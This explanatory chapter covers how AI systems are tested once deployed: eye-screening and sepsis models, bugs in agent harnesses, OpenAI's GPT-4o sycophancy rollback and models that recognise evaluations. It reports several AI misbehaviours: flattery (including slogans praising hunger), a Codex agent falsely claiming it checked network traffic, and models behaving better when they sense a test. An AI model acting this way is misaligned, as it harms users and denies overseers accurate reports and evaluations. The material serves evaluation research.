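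Rejecting a blurred photograph is sensible, because a guess could miss a disease that causes blindness. But an accuracy score that covers only gradable images leaves out the unnecessary referrals that rejections cause. Suppose 1,000 patients with healthy eyes come to a clinic, and the model rejects the photographs of 200 and has a specificity of 95% on the rest. It wrongly refers 40 of the 800 patients it assesses, and the 200 whose photographs it rejected also go to a specialist. The accuracy score would include only 40 of these 240 unnecessary trips.

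Some nurses hoped to learn from the system, or to use its results to persuade doctors who dismissed their readings. "They don't believe us," one nurse said. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

The researchers also improved the procedure for handling rejected images. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that eye specialists began to review these images alongside the patient's medical records, instead of the clinic referring every such patient automatically. This reduced unnecessary travel without changing the model. The problem was the rule for what to do when the model gave no answer, and the team probably wouldn't have noticed it without visiting the clinics.

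### The prospective study

A *prospective study* sets out its patients and measurements in advance and then follows what happens. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, ran one at nine Thai primary-care sites with 7,651 patients. The system gave each patient a result on the spot. These are the results for disease that threatened the patient's sight:

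| | Google's system | Thai retina specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Positive results that were right | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The system caught about 91 of every 100 patients with serious disease, and the specialists caught about 85. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A far larger share of the system's positive results were correct than for any of the sepsis alerts, partly because serious eye disease was more common among these patients. At a prevalence of 4.1%, the figure for sepsis in Michigan, the formula would give a share of about 45% instead of 79%.

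The fieldwork for the two Thai papers overlapped, so they don't describe a failure and its later repair. Raumviboonsuk's team enrolled patients from December 2018 to March 2020, and had finished before the paper on the nurses came out in April 2020. Beede writes that she and her colleagues worked alongside a study of the system's accuracy, which was almost certainly this one. The papers differ mainly in what they measured, and their results are compatible because a system can read photographs as well as a specialist and still make patients wait all morning.

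This makes the Thai work a good model for deployment testing, and the work required no new theory of testing. The researchers tested the system with ordinary patients, cameras and clinic staff, and its advice affected patients' care. To protect patients, a Thai retina specialist also read every image. A separate panel of specialists supplied the correct answers, so the researchers could measure the errors of both the system and the people checking it. Meanwhile, other researchers observed the nurses, and the team changed the procedure when they found a problem.

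Raumviboonsuk and colleagues excluded anyone whose eyes the nurses couldn't photograph. They referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines eye disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it doesn't show how much of the extra work came from bad photographs. A referral also helps only if a specialist has time to see the patient. In a 2022 commentary, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee describe benefits such as patients being more likely to follow up a referral as "implied but unproven". They add that Thailand's usual graders are not retina specialists, so a cheaper version of the scheme that relied on them might be less accurate.

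### From old records to a randomised trial

Medical researchers can gather evidence about a model in four steps, each closer to normal use than the one before, but few products go through all four in order.

External validation on old records is the easiest step. The 2024 Michigan team needed no new patients because the hospital had already stored the scores. This step shows whether a model's accuracy carries over to other patients and can reveal large differences between products. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), Indian researchers tested several eye-screening systems and found sensitivities from 60% to 98% and specificities from 14% to 96%. But old records can't show whether data will reach the model in time or what staff will do with the result.

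A shadow run adds the live data feed. Engineers have to connect the model to the hospital's records and match each input to its local equivalent, so the run also tests the integration. It takes months of work, during which patients get no benefit, and sometimes it isn't practical. Wong and Currey's team wanted to run both versions of the sepsis model silently, but the four health systems already relied on the alerts.

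A shadow run is still an open-loop test, because the hidden scores can't change what doctors do. Once staff see an alert, the loop closes, which affects the measurements as well as the patients. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as septic only if doctors order both a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can therefore contribute to the diagnosis it is scored against. Wong and Currey's team checked for this and found that the rate of sepsis did not change after the new version went live, which is reassuring. But the old version was already issuing alerts, so the comparison can't show how the first alerts affected the rate.

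A prospective study in which staff see the system's results also tests the staff and the procedures. It takes much more effort, because someone has to protect patients from a system that may be wrong. In Thailand, specialists read the images from all 7,651 patients, which was the work the system was supposed to save.

Even then, it may be unclear whether patients do better than they would have without the system. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced an alert based on Epic's model. But the hospital was also running a campaign to improve sepsis care, which may have led staff to record milder cases. That would lower the death rate even if the alert prevented no deaths.

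Comparing doctors who respond quickly with those who don't has a similar weakness. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, describes a study of another sepsis alert, TREWS, at five hospitals. The death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose doctors confirmed the alert within three hours. Those patients may have differed in other ways, such as having clearer symptoms or being on less busy wards.

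A *randomised trial* deals with this by using chance to decide which patients or wards get the alert. The main drawback is that it needs many patients. About 10% of the septic patients at the four US health systems died in hospital. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 9%, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, a trial would need about 13,500 septic patients in each group, or 27,000 in all. The four-system study had 7,401 among its 227,091 visits. If the alert cut deaths by nearly a fifth, as the TREWS figures suggest, about 3,700 per group would be enough. Randomising whole wards would usually take more patients, because those on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

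Researchers can save time by measuring something that changes sooner, such as how quickly patients get antibiotics. This is a reasonable compromise if earlier treatment is known to help, but an alert can also lead doctors to give antibiotics to people who don't need them.

### Evidence and approval

Most medical AI does not seem to get close to a randomised trial. Dutta and colleagues write that researchers have reported thousands of sepsis models, but relatively few studies have shown any effect on patients. The before-and-after study is the only one they know of that suggests better outcomes with Epic's model. Eye screening is one of the best-studied uses of medical AI, yet the review *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* reports that most of the evidence there also concerns accuracy rather than patients' health.

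Wong and Currey's team write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's model, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, four years after the Michigan study.

Regulators have sometimes required more. In 2018, IDx-DR, another eye-screening system, became the first AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared to detect diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. Its main trial took place at ten primary-care clinics and included 900 patients. IDx-DR caught 87.2% of the cases it was meant to detect, where the FDA's benchmark was 85%, and correctly cleared 90.7% of the other patients, where the benchmark was 82.5%. The trial was prospective and took place in the kind of clinic that would use the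 product, so it was much stronger evidence than a score on stored photographs.

But a benchmark of this kind sets a minimum only for accuracy, not for the whole service. In 2020 MIT Technology Review reported that the rules for FDA clearance and Europe's CE mark focused mainly on accuracy and did not explicitly require a product to improve patients' outcomes. Google's system already had a CE mark, which was valid in Thailand, when the nurses had trouble with dark rooms and slow connections.

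Checks after approval can take fairly little work. Google's eye-screening algorithm has assessed more than 600,000 patients in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe disease, based on a random sample of 4,537 patients, less than 1% of the total. The algorithm graded all the severe cases it missed as moderate rather than healthy. Brant's team recommend that developers of all such algorithms monitor them in use and publish the results.

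## The software around language-model agents

A language model only produces text, so an agent relies on its harness, the software around the model, to edit a file or search a database. Xiong, Ge and colleagues report in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) that the harness of OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose agent, has more than 196,000 lines of code. A better model can't make up for faults in this software, just as better weights would not have supplied the marker whose absence disrupted Kimi K2's output on vLLM.

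### Following one tool call

When a programmer asks a coding agent to save its work in git, a system that records versions of code, the model writes a request to run a git command, with a short message describing the change. The harness then has four jobs, and it can fail at any of them even if the model's request is correct. The three real cases below come from *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of bug reports from four open-source agent projects.

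- *Reading the request.* The harness has to find the tool's name and arguments in the model's text, and a strict parser can reject a usable answer. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, once asked a model for YES or NO and couldn't interpret replies such as "Not relevant (NO)".
- *Checking permission.* The harness compares the request with its rules or asks the user. A harness might ask before its file tool deletes a document but let a shell command delete the same document without asking.
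- *Running the tool.* In Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, a model wrote a valid git message with some words between backticks. The harness passed the message through the shell, which treats text between backticks as a command, so those words vanished from the message.
- *Returning the result.* The harness adds the tool's output to the text that the model reads next, and shortens this text when it gets too long. In OpenAI's Codex, one shortened version left out the files that the agent had already edited. The agent drew up a new plan and waited for the user instead of carrying on.

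The model then writes its next request, and the cycle may repeat dozens or hundreds of times.

Chen's team narrowed 32,373 reports to 3,037 bugs that people had actively discussed. Of these, 255 (8.4%) appeared only when the model produced a particular kind of output. The most common symptom, in 108 of the 255, was a wrong result with no warning. Another 71 bugs crashed the session, 34 displayed an error message instead of a reply, 33 trapped the agent in a loop and nine made it hang.

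The harness strongly affects which symptom the user sees, so a test of the model alone can't predict it. When a model supplied tool arguments that the harness couldn't handle, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases. Gemini CLI sent the error back to the model and got stuck retrying in 13 of 29 cases. CrewAI, another toolkit, displayed the raw error in 5 of 7.

However, only some of the 255 bugs are harness faults. In the largest group, 67 cases, the model ignored an instruction. The category for valid actions that the harness couldn't manage has only 23 cases, though some bugs in other categories, such as the lost words in backticks, also fit. Developers changed the harness in 62 cases and blamed the model in 39. They responded to another 116 without settling where the fix belonged, and didn't respond to the other 38. One user suggested that Codex check whether a file had changed before overwriting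 it. An OpenAI developer answered that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level".

Xiong and colleagues cite this work as evidence that bugs between model and harness are prevalent, but only 8.4% of the discussed bugs depended on what the model wrote. The true share is probably higher, because users are less likely to notice and report a silent error than a crash, though nobody knows by how much.

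### How much of the harness developers test

Xiong's team measured how thoroughly developers test the code that handles model output. They chose ten GitHub projects with at least 10,000 stars and runnable tests. Their analysis program finds every call to a model, then follows the reply through variables and function calls. It labels a line *model-dependent* if the line uses a value derived from the reply, or runs only because of a decision based on such a value. For example, code that looks up the tool named in the reply is model-dependent, as is code that handles the tool's result, but code that opens a log file before the model replies is not. On average, 22% of the lines and 32% of the branches were model-dependent.

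The team used three measures:

- *Line coverage* is the share of executable lines that at least one test runs.
- *Branch coverage* is the share of possible outcomes of the code's decisions that the tests produce. Suppose the harness runs a command only if the user approves. A test in which the user approves can run every line, but it covers only one of the two outcomes.
- *Mutation score* is the share of deliberate faults that the tests detect. A program makes a small change to the code, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than", and reruns the tests. The tests detect the change if one that used to pass now fails.

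Mutation scores are useful because a test can run code without checking what it does. Such a test raises coverage but detects very few faults.

For model-dependent code, average line coverage was 44% and the average mutation score was 34%. About 38% of the deliberate faults were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that the tests ran without failing. The tests therefore detected only a little more than half of the faults in the code they ran.

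Individual projects varied widely around these averages. RD-Agent, which automates data research, had 5% line coverage and a mutation score of 4%, while Kimi Code, Moonshot's coding agent, had 93% and 71%. The four largest projects also had the four highest line coverages, so an average weighted by size would be higher. But the team excluded projects without a working set of tests, so agents in general may well score lower.

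Xiong and colleagues attribute Kimi Code's result to its reusable testing tools. Kimi Code's developers wrote helpers that produce well-formed fake replies, play back scripted exchanges and imitate the servers the agent contacts. OpenClaw's tests also use many fakes, but its developers assemble them case by case, and its line coverage was 57%. The explanation is plausible, but comparing two projects can't rule out others, such as a difference in the time each team spent on tests.

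### Whether model-dependent code gets less testing

The team emphasise that model-dependent code receives limited testing despite its importance. That doesn't necessarily mean that it receives less testing than other code, and the two kinds of coverage point in opposite directions:

| Average coverage | Lines | Branches |
|---|---|---|
| Model-dependent code | 44.3% | 41.2% |
| Whole project | 49.5% | 36.8% |
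| Everything except model-dependent code | about 52% | about 36% |

The last row is calculated from the team's figures for each project. Model-dependent code has lower line coverage than the rest of the code but slightly higher branch coverage.

Branch coverage is probably a fairer comparison than line coverage. Supporting code contains many imports, definitions and settings, which run as soon as a test loads the file and so count as covered even if no test checks them. In RD-Agent, the tests run about 24% of the lines outside the model-dependent code but only about 2% of the branches.

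Model-dependent code had higher branch coverage than the whole project in six of the ten projects and lower coverage in the other four, and Roo Code and Kimi Code account for most of its average lead. The team did not calculate mutation scores for the other code. So the study shows that developers leave much of their code untested, but not that they test the code that handles model output less than the rest.

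Some parts of that code get much less testing than others. Xiong's team examined 700 decisions in the model-dependent code and found that tests produced every outcome for 26% of them and no outcome for 50%. The share with every outcome tested was 50% for policy checks (15 of 30), 38% for handling tool requests, 18% for handling tool results, 18% for error recovery and 14% for coordinating the agent's steps. A tool request is easy to fake because it has a fixed format, but to test error recovery, a developer has to recreate everything that led up to the error.

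### A test generator and the bugs it found

Xiong and colleagues also built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for model-dependent code that existing tests miss. Its main advantage over general test generators is that it looks up how the harness defines its messages and tool requests, so the fake model replies in its tests have the right fields. In two hours per project, it raised line coverage of model-dependent code by an average of 26 percentage points. A version without the lookup tool and the related instructions raised coverage by about half as much.

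Higher coverage is only useful if the tests find faults, so the team collected 250 old bugs that the projects' existing tests had missed. HarnessTester found 43 of them, while the best general-purpose generators found two. HarnessTester still missed 83% of the bugs, even though the team specified which functions to test.

The team then ran HarnessTester on 100 functions from each of 11 current codebases and found 122 bugs, or about one for every nine functions. Of these, 34 were already known and 88 were new. Eleven of the new bugs were in Roo Code, which had closed its repository to new reports, so no one could have confirmed them. Developers confirmed 69 of the other 77, or 90%.

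The computing cost was $82, which excludes the work of checking each failed test by hand. In the experiment with old bugs, seven of the 50 apparent discoveries were false alarms, typically because a fake reply broke the harness's rules or the test required something the harness had never guaranteed. New bugs have no repaired version to compare with, so their rate of false alarms, which the paper doesn't report, may be much higher.

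Test coverage was a rather poor predictor of how many bugs HarnessTester found in a project. It found five in Kimi Code, which had the best coverage, but only seven in GPT Researcher, where existing tests ran 11% of the model-dependent lines. It found 15 in OpenClaw. The tool may work better on some projects than on others, so these counts can't be used to rank the projects by quality.

One of the new bugs was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. It replaces passwords and other secrets with labels before saving a record of its actions. The code checked text and lists of text, but not lists inside other lists. If a model put a secret into a table of rows and columns, the saved file would contain it in full. Because the model's request would be valid and the tool could run correctly, a benchmark that checks whether the agent completed its task would probably miss the leak.

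### Safeguards and tests in 157 projects

Browser Use also appears in a broader survey by Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, which examined 157 open-source agents with at least 100 GitHub stars in May 2026. Safeguards were common. Of the 148 projects whose agents could run commands, 93% had some form of approval or authorisation and 70% could isolate the agent from the rest of the computer. Of the 155 with credentials to protect, 64% had a way to manage or hide them.

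A safeguard on one route to an action does not cover other routes to the same action. In 152 projects, Dai's team found several routes to similar actions, such as a file tool and a shell that could both change the same file. The team treats these overlaps as places to check for gaps, not as confirmed vulnerabilities.

The survey counts projects that have at least one test of each type:

| Type of test | Projects | Share |
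|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt injection and similar attacks | 8 | 5.1% |

*Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in a web page or file so that the model follows them instead of the user's. It is a serious threat to an agent that reads text written by strangers and can run commands, so eight projects is very few.

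Dai and colleagues conclude that tests rarely target boundary violations, attacks or failures over several steps. Their counts clearly support this only for attacks. They found security tests in 60.5% of projects and describe them as tests of boundaries around powerful actions. Many of the evaluations check how an agent behaves over several steps. These tests may still be rare, but the table can't show it because it counts a project with one such test the same as a project with 500. The team also saw only public files, and companies may keep their most sensitive tests private.

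A test also may not cover every route. According to the survey, Browser Use's tests check that it removes sensitive values from action results, but HarnessTester found that Browser Use could still leave secrets in the saved history.

An earlier paper, *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025), examined tests from 39 toolkits and 439 applications. More than 70% of the testing effort went into predictable parts, such as tools and workflows. Less than 5% went into the part where the model plans what to do, and around 1% of tests concerned prompts. This gap matters because the prompt describes the model's tools and how to request them. Changing a sentence in it can therefore break a connection even when the code stays the same.

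*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites a study of open-source agents in which only 7% to 8% of tests covered qualities such as security, speed and resilience. Most of those tests concerned security, so there were very few tests of what happens when, for example, a tool takes too long to answer.

### Benchmarks and integration tests

An agent benchmark is an end-to-end test whose result is a success rate over many tasks. Huo's team note that newer benchmarks such as τ-bench and OSWorld check the state of the system after the task, for example whether a database has the right entry. This is much better than trusting the agent's own report. In one Codex case that Chen and colleagues describe, the agent said it had checked network traffic in a browser, but the harness had recorded no such tool call.

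An agent's success rate doesn't show whether the model or the harness caused its failures. Suppose each task takes 20 tool calls, and the harness damages 1% of the results it returns. If any damaged result ruins the task, the agent will complete 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of its tasks even with a perfect model. A perfect harness with a model that fails 18% of the tasks would get the same score, but the first system needs repairs to its harness and the second needs a better model.

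An integration test would isolate the connection. For the Gemini CLI bug, an engineer could write a fake model reply containing a git message with backticks, let the real harness run the command in an empty project, and compare the saved message with the original. The test needs no model, runs quickly, and fails every time until someone fixes the bug. A benchmark would reveal the same bug only if the model happened to use backticks and the scoring program checked the message.

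However, an integration test with a fake reply covers only situations someone has thought of, and the fake may not resemble the model's actual replies. It would also have missed the problem with Kimi K2 on vLLM, because a fake reply skips the template that turns a conversation into the model's input. Developers therefore need at least some tests that send requests to the real model, as well as benchmarks to expose failures nobody predicted.

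### Tests for outputs that vary

Conventional tests compare the output with one correct answer, but an agent may give a different acceptable answer each time. Hasan and colleagues imagine an assistant that controls a smart home. Before a model update, it turns on the lights when the user says "It's too dark to read". After the update, it sometimes asks whether the user would like a lamp on, which is also a polite and relevant response but leaves the lights off.

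A tester can check the *trace*, the record of the agent's steps, instead of the wording of its reply. The test passes if the trace contains a request to turn on the lights, whatever the agent says. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) combine such checks with fake model replies, which make each run repeatable. Their case studies suggest that this makes the cause of a failure easier to find, but they acknowledge that they did not compare the approach quantitatively with ordinary development. Huo's team add that traces are usually kept in separate monitoring products, so developers look at them while fixing a bug but seldom turn what they learn into a permanent test.

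Recorded traces can also help engineers reproduce a bug. Chen's team recommend saving the model output that triggered it and feeding that output to the repaired harness, instead of waiting for the model to produce it again. This is a good way to check a repair, but it is an open-loop test, meaning that the recorded replies stay the same even when the harness behaves differently. If the new harness returns an error message where the old one returned nothing, the next recorded reply will still be the one the model gave after receiving nothing.

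To find out whether a new prompt or model has made the agent worse, engineers have to run it. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes running each scenario many times and estimating the probability of a pass. If the agent passes a share p̂ of n runs, the 95% confidence interval is:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. If the required rate is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its runs, the verdict depends on the number of runs:

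| Runs | Confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79% to 96% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

The "inconclusive" verdict is sensible because it stops a team from treating a lucky run as proof. But with this method, engineers need about 215 runs of each version to have a 90% chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

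The cost of testing an agent varies widely. Bhardwaj estimates that 5,000 runs of a complex agent, 100 for each of 50 scenarios, would cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 per run. The 7,605 runs in his own experiments cost $227, or about three cents each. At that price, 5,000 runs would cost about $150.

*Sequential testing* reduces the number of runs by stopping once the evidence is strong enough. Suppose engineers want to know whether the pass rate is 90% or has fallen to 80%. A failure is twice as likely at 80% as at 90%, so each failure doubles the odds in favour of 80%. Each pass multiplies the odds in favour of 90% by 9/8, so it takes about six passes to offset one failure. With the error rates above, testing stops when the odds reach 18 to 1 in favour of 80% or 9.5 to 1 in favour of 90%. Five failures or 20 passes in a row would be enough.

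Bhardwaj says this takes an average of 52 runs if the agent is still at 90% and 34 if it has dropped to 80%, compared with 109 for a test of fixed length. His formulas give about 54 in both cases, which saves about half the runs. In his experiments he reports saving 78%, which would be possible if the agents nearly always passed, because the test can then finish in little more than 20 runs.

Running many scenarios also makes false alarms more likely. If each of 50 scenarios has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, each check has a 92% chance of at least one. Bhardwaj corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence from each scenario, which takes more runs.

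Some of AgentAssay's other savings come from asking an easier question. The paper reports a 100% saving from analysing old traces because this needs no new runs, but old traces can't show how a new version behaves. Another technique converts each trace into a short list of numbers describing, for example, which tools the agent used. The paper reports that this had an 86% chance of detecting changes that pass/fail results had no chance of detecting. A change in behaviour isn't necessarily a fault, though. An agent might use fewer tools because it has become more efficient. The method is useful for deciding which traces a person should read.

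Engineers can also run fewer tasks. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 ways of choosing tasks from ten agent benchmarks. One method groups tasks by features such as their length and the software project they come from, then takes tasks from each group in turn. For an agent using GPT-5.2 Codex, running 100 tasks chosen this way from a 500-task programming benchmark gave a success rate within 0.8 percentage points of the full result and cut the cost from $225 to $47. This example makes the method look slightly better than it is, because even 100 randomly chosen tasks would typically give a rate only about three points off. The method had the lowest typical error on five of the ten benchmarks.

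A different method, having a language model pick the tasks that looked hardest, worked better for finding failures. The agent failed 53% of those tasks, compared with 27% of randomly chosen ones. Asgari's team therefore does not recommend any single method for both purposes.

None of these methods determines how many different situations a team should test. Huo and colleagues write that there is no widely accepted measure of test adequacy for agents. Bhardwaj proposes several, including the share of available tools that the agent uses during testing. An agent that uses three of its ten tools would score 30%, so the team would know that seven were untested. But one trivial call is enough to count a tool as covered, so a team could reach 100% without testing whether the tools work with unusual inputs or after an earlier step has failed.

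## A chatbot update that passed its pre-release tests

Serving faults and harness bugs lie in the software around a model, but the model itself can also be at fault. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran its chatbot ChatGPT, after checks that included a trial with real users. Three days after finishing the release, the company began withdrawing the update because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the pursuit of human approval with answers that look preferable but are no better.

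OpenAI published two accounts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, is short and attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from 2 May, describes the training and the review in more detail. Willison (2025) found the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of an outage. Neither account gives figures for the test results, so outsiders cannot check OpenAI's description of them.

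### What changed in training

In the last part of training, the model writes replies, several *reward signals* score them, and the training program makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. How the signals are weighted matters as much as which signals are used.

Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. The main signal gives 0.8 to a reply that criticises the plan and 0.5 to one that praises it, while a user-approval signal gives them 0.4 and 0.8. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, criticism wins by 0.72 to 0.56. At equal weights, praise wins by 0.65 to 0.60, although no signal has changed its opinion of either reply. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its own weights.)

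The April update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

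Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. The case resembles the captioning system in which a better object list led to a worse caption, except that OpenAI did test the combined model before releasing it, though not for sycophancy.

### The checks before release

OpenAI ran the model on stored questions covering mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, and the scores were generally good. A small user trial also looked favourable. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with harm caused by malicious users, whereas a sycophantic model can harm its own user. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but the release process did not yet include their work.

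Expert testers also talked to the model. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it in these sessions. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between favorable measurements and its testers' vague unease. It released the update because the users in the trial seemed to like it, and later called this "the wrong call", which is easier to see in hindsight. The company doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so outsiders can't judge how reliable such feelings are. But OpenAI could have tried to find out what felt off and measure it, a less drastic step than blocking the release.

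### Why approval can rise as answers get worse

OpenAI's trial with users was an A/B test, which randomly assigns each user a version. A difference in ratings larger than chance would explain therefore comes from the version rather than from differences between users. OpenAI's trials compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use.

Random assignment makes the comparison between the two versions fair, but user approval can still be a poor measure of quality. Suppose 5% of rated conversations involve a bad plan. The old version challenges the plan in 80% of them and endorses it in the rest, while the new version challenges it in only 40%. Users give a thumbs-up to 40% of the challenges and 60% of the endorsements. In these conversations, approval rises from 44% to 52%, while the share of bad plans endorsed triples from 20% to 60%.

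If nothing else changes, overall approval rises by 0.4 percentage points. With roughly 240,000 ratings per version, a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and the company would count it as an improvement. A larger trial would only make engineers more confident in the wrong conclusion. Testing on real users instead of stored questions doesn't help either, because the users' reactions mislead the engineers.

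Reading the conversations would be far more efficient. To detect a fall from 80% to 40% in how often the model challenges bad plans, reviewers need only 20 to 25 relevant conversations from each version. They could find that many in 400 to 500 randomly chosen conversations. But someone has to think of checking for the change, and a tester's unease can prompt them to do so.

Average approval can also be misleading when users dislike the flattery. If approval falls by ten points in the 5% of conversations with bad plans but rises by one point in the rest, the average still goes up.

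Timing is also a problem, because people usually rate a reply right after reading it. Someone who asks whether to leave a job may enjoy the encouragement but regret the decision months later. OpenAI admitted that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This change should catch some regrets, but not cases where the user never learns that the advice was bad.

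### Four days in April

In a *staged release*, a company gives a new version to a small share of users and increases that share if the measurements stay good. A fault then reaches fewer people, and the company can compare the results with those of users who still have the old version.

OpenAI's trial was effectively a first stage, but the remaining stages were very quick. The company started the main release on Thursday 24 April, completed it on Friday, and spent the next two days monitoring usage and feedback. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

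Users had meanwhile found the problem themselves. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which credits Bloomberg, one person pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT wrote slogans praising hunger.

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If OpenAI had held the rollout at 1% of users over the weekend, the update would have been available to about five million people. A slower rollout would have helped only if staff had looked beyond the approval figures, which had been favourable from the start. Each stage also has to last long enough for the relevant evidence to appear, which might take a day for rude replies and months for bad advice.

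OpenAI then changed its process in several ways:

- *Blocking.* Problems with behaviour, including deception and personality, can now stop a release even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the trial looks good.
- *New measurements.* The company began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and promised better trials.
- *Volunteers.* Some updates will go first to users who choose to try them and comment.
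- *Announcements.* OpenAI had not announced the April update because it expected the effects to be subtle. It now plans to announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

The first change is probably the most important, because it deals with the decision that went wrong. Volunteers can describe problems that no button records, but they choose whether to take part, so their ratings can't replace a randomised comparison.

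### Models that recognise a test

A sycophancy evaluation is useful only if the model flatters the tester as much as it would flatter a user. In factory inspection, matching the test to real use mostly means matching the lighting and cameras. But recent language models can recognize that they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and some then act differently.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the figures on evaluation awareness in the company's safety report, or system card. An investigating program used tools that read the model's internal activity to review transcripts of behaviour tests,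 and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test seemed to influence a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a much higher figure in its own tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend. This is compatible with the 43% figure because the two organisations used different tests, and a model can consider the possibility without acting on it.

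OpenAI's summary says GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, but Mowshowitz (2026), who reports this in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gives no rate. He expects future Astra models always to be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes course. One comparison can't establish that, but Anthropic's figures also show an increase. Training itself may contribute. A speaker in the older talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a single training run in which the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% early on to 20.6% late in the run.

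A model's awareness of being tested matters for testing only if it changes the model's behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that the effect can be large. Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in a test environment in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a behaviour benchmark. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

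The result is tentative, as peralice stresses, because it comes from one environment with a very obvious hint. But Fable 5.2 also took shortcuts in only about 10% of runs across a benchmark of such environments, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. It then exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming task, so the benchmark may have made the model look more honest than it is in normal work.

### What a recognised test can establish

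Let a be the share of test cases that the model recognises as tests, t its rate of misbehaviour in those cases, and u its rate when it thinks the situation is real. The test then measures:

a × t + (1 − a) × u

The same formula gives the misbehaviour rate in service if a is replaced by the share of real conversations that the model mistakes for tests. If, for illustration, t is 7% and u is 34%, a model that recognises 90% of tests has a misbehaviour rate of 9.7% in testing. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its rate in service is 32.7%, more than three times as high.

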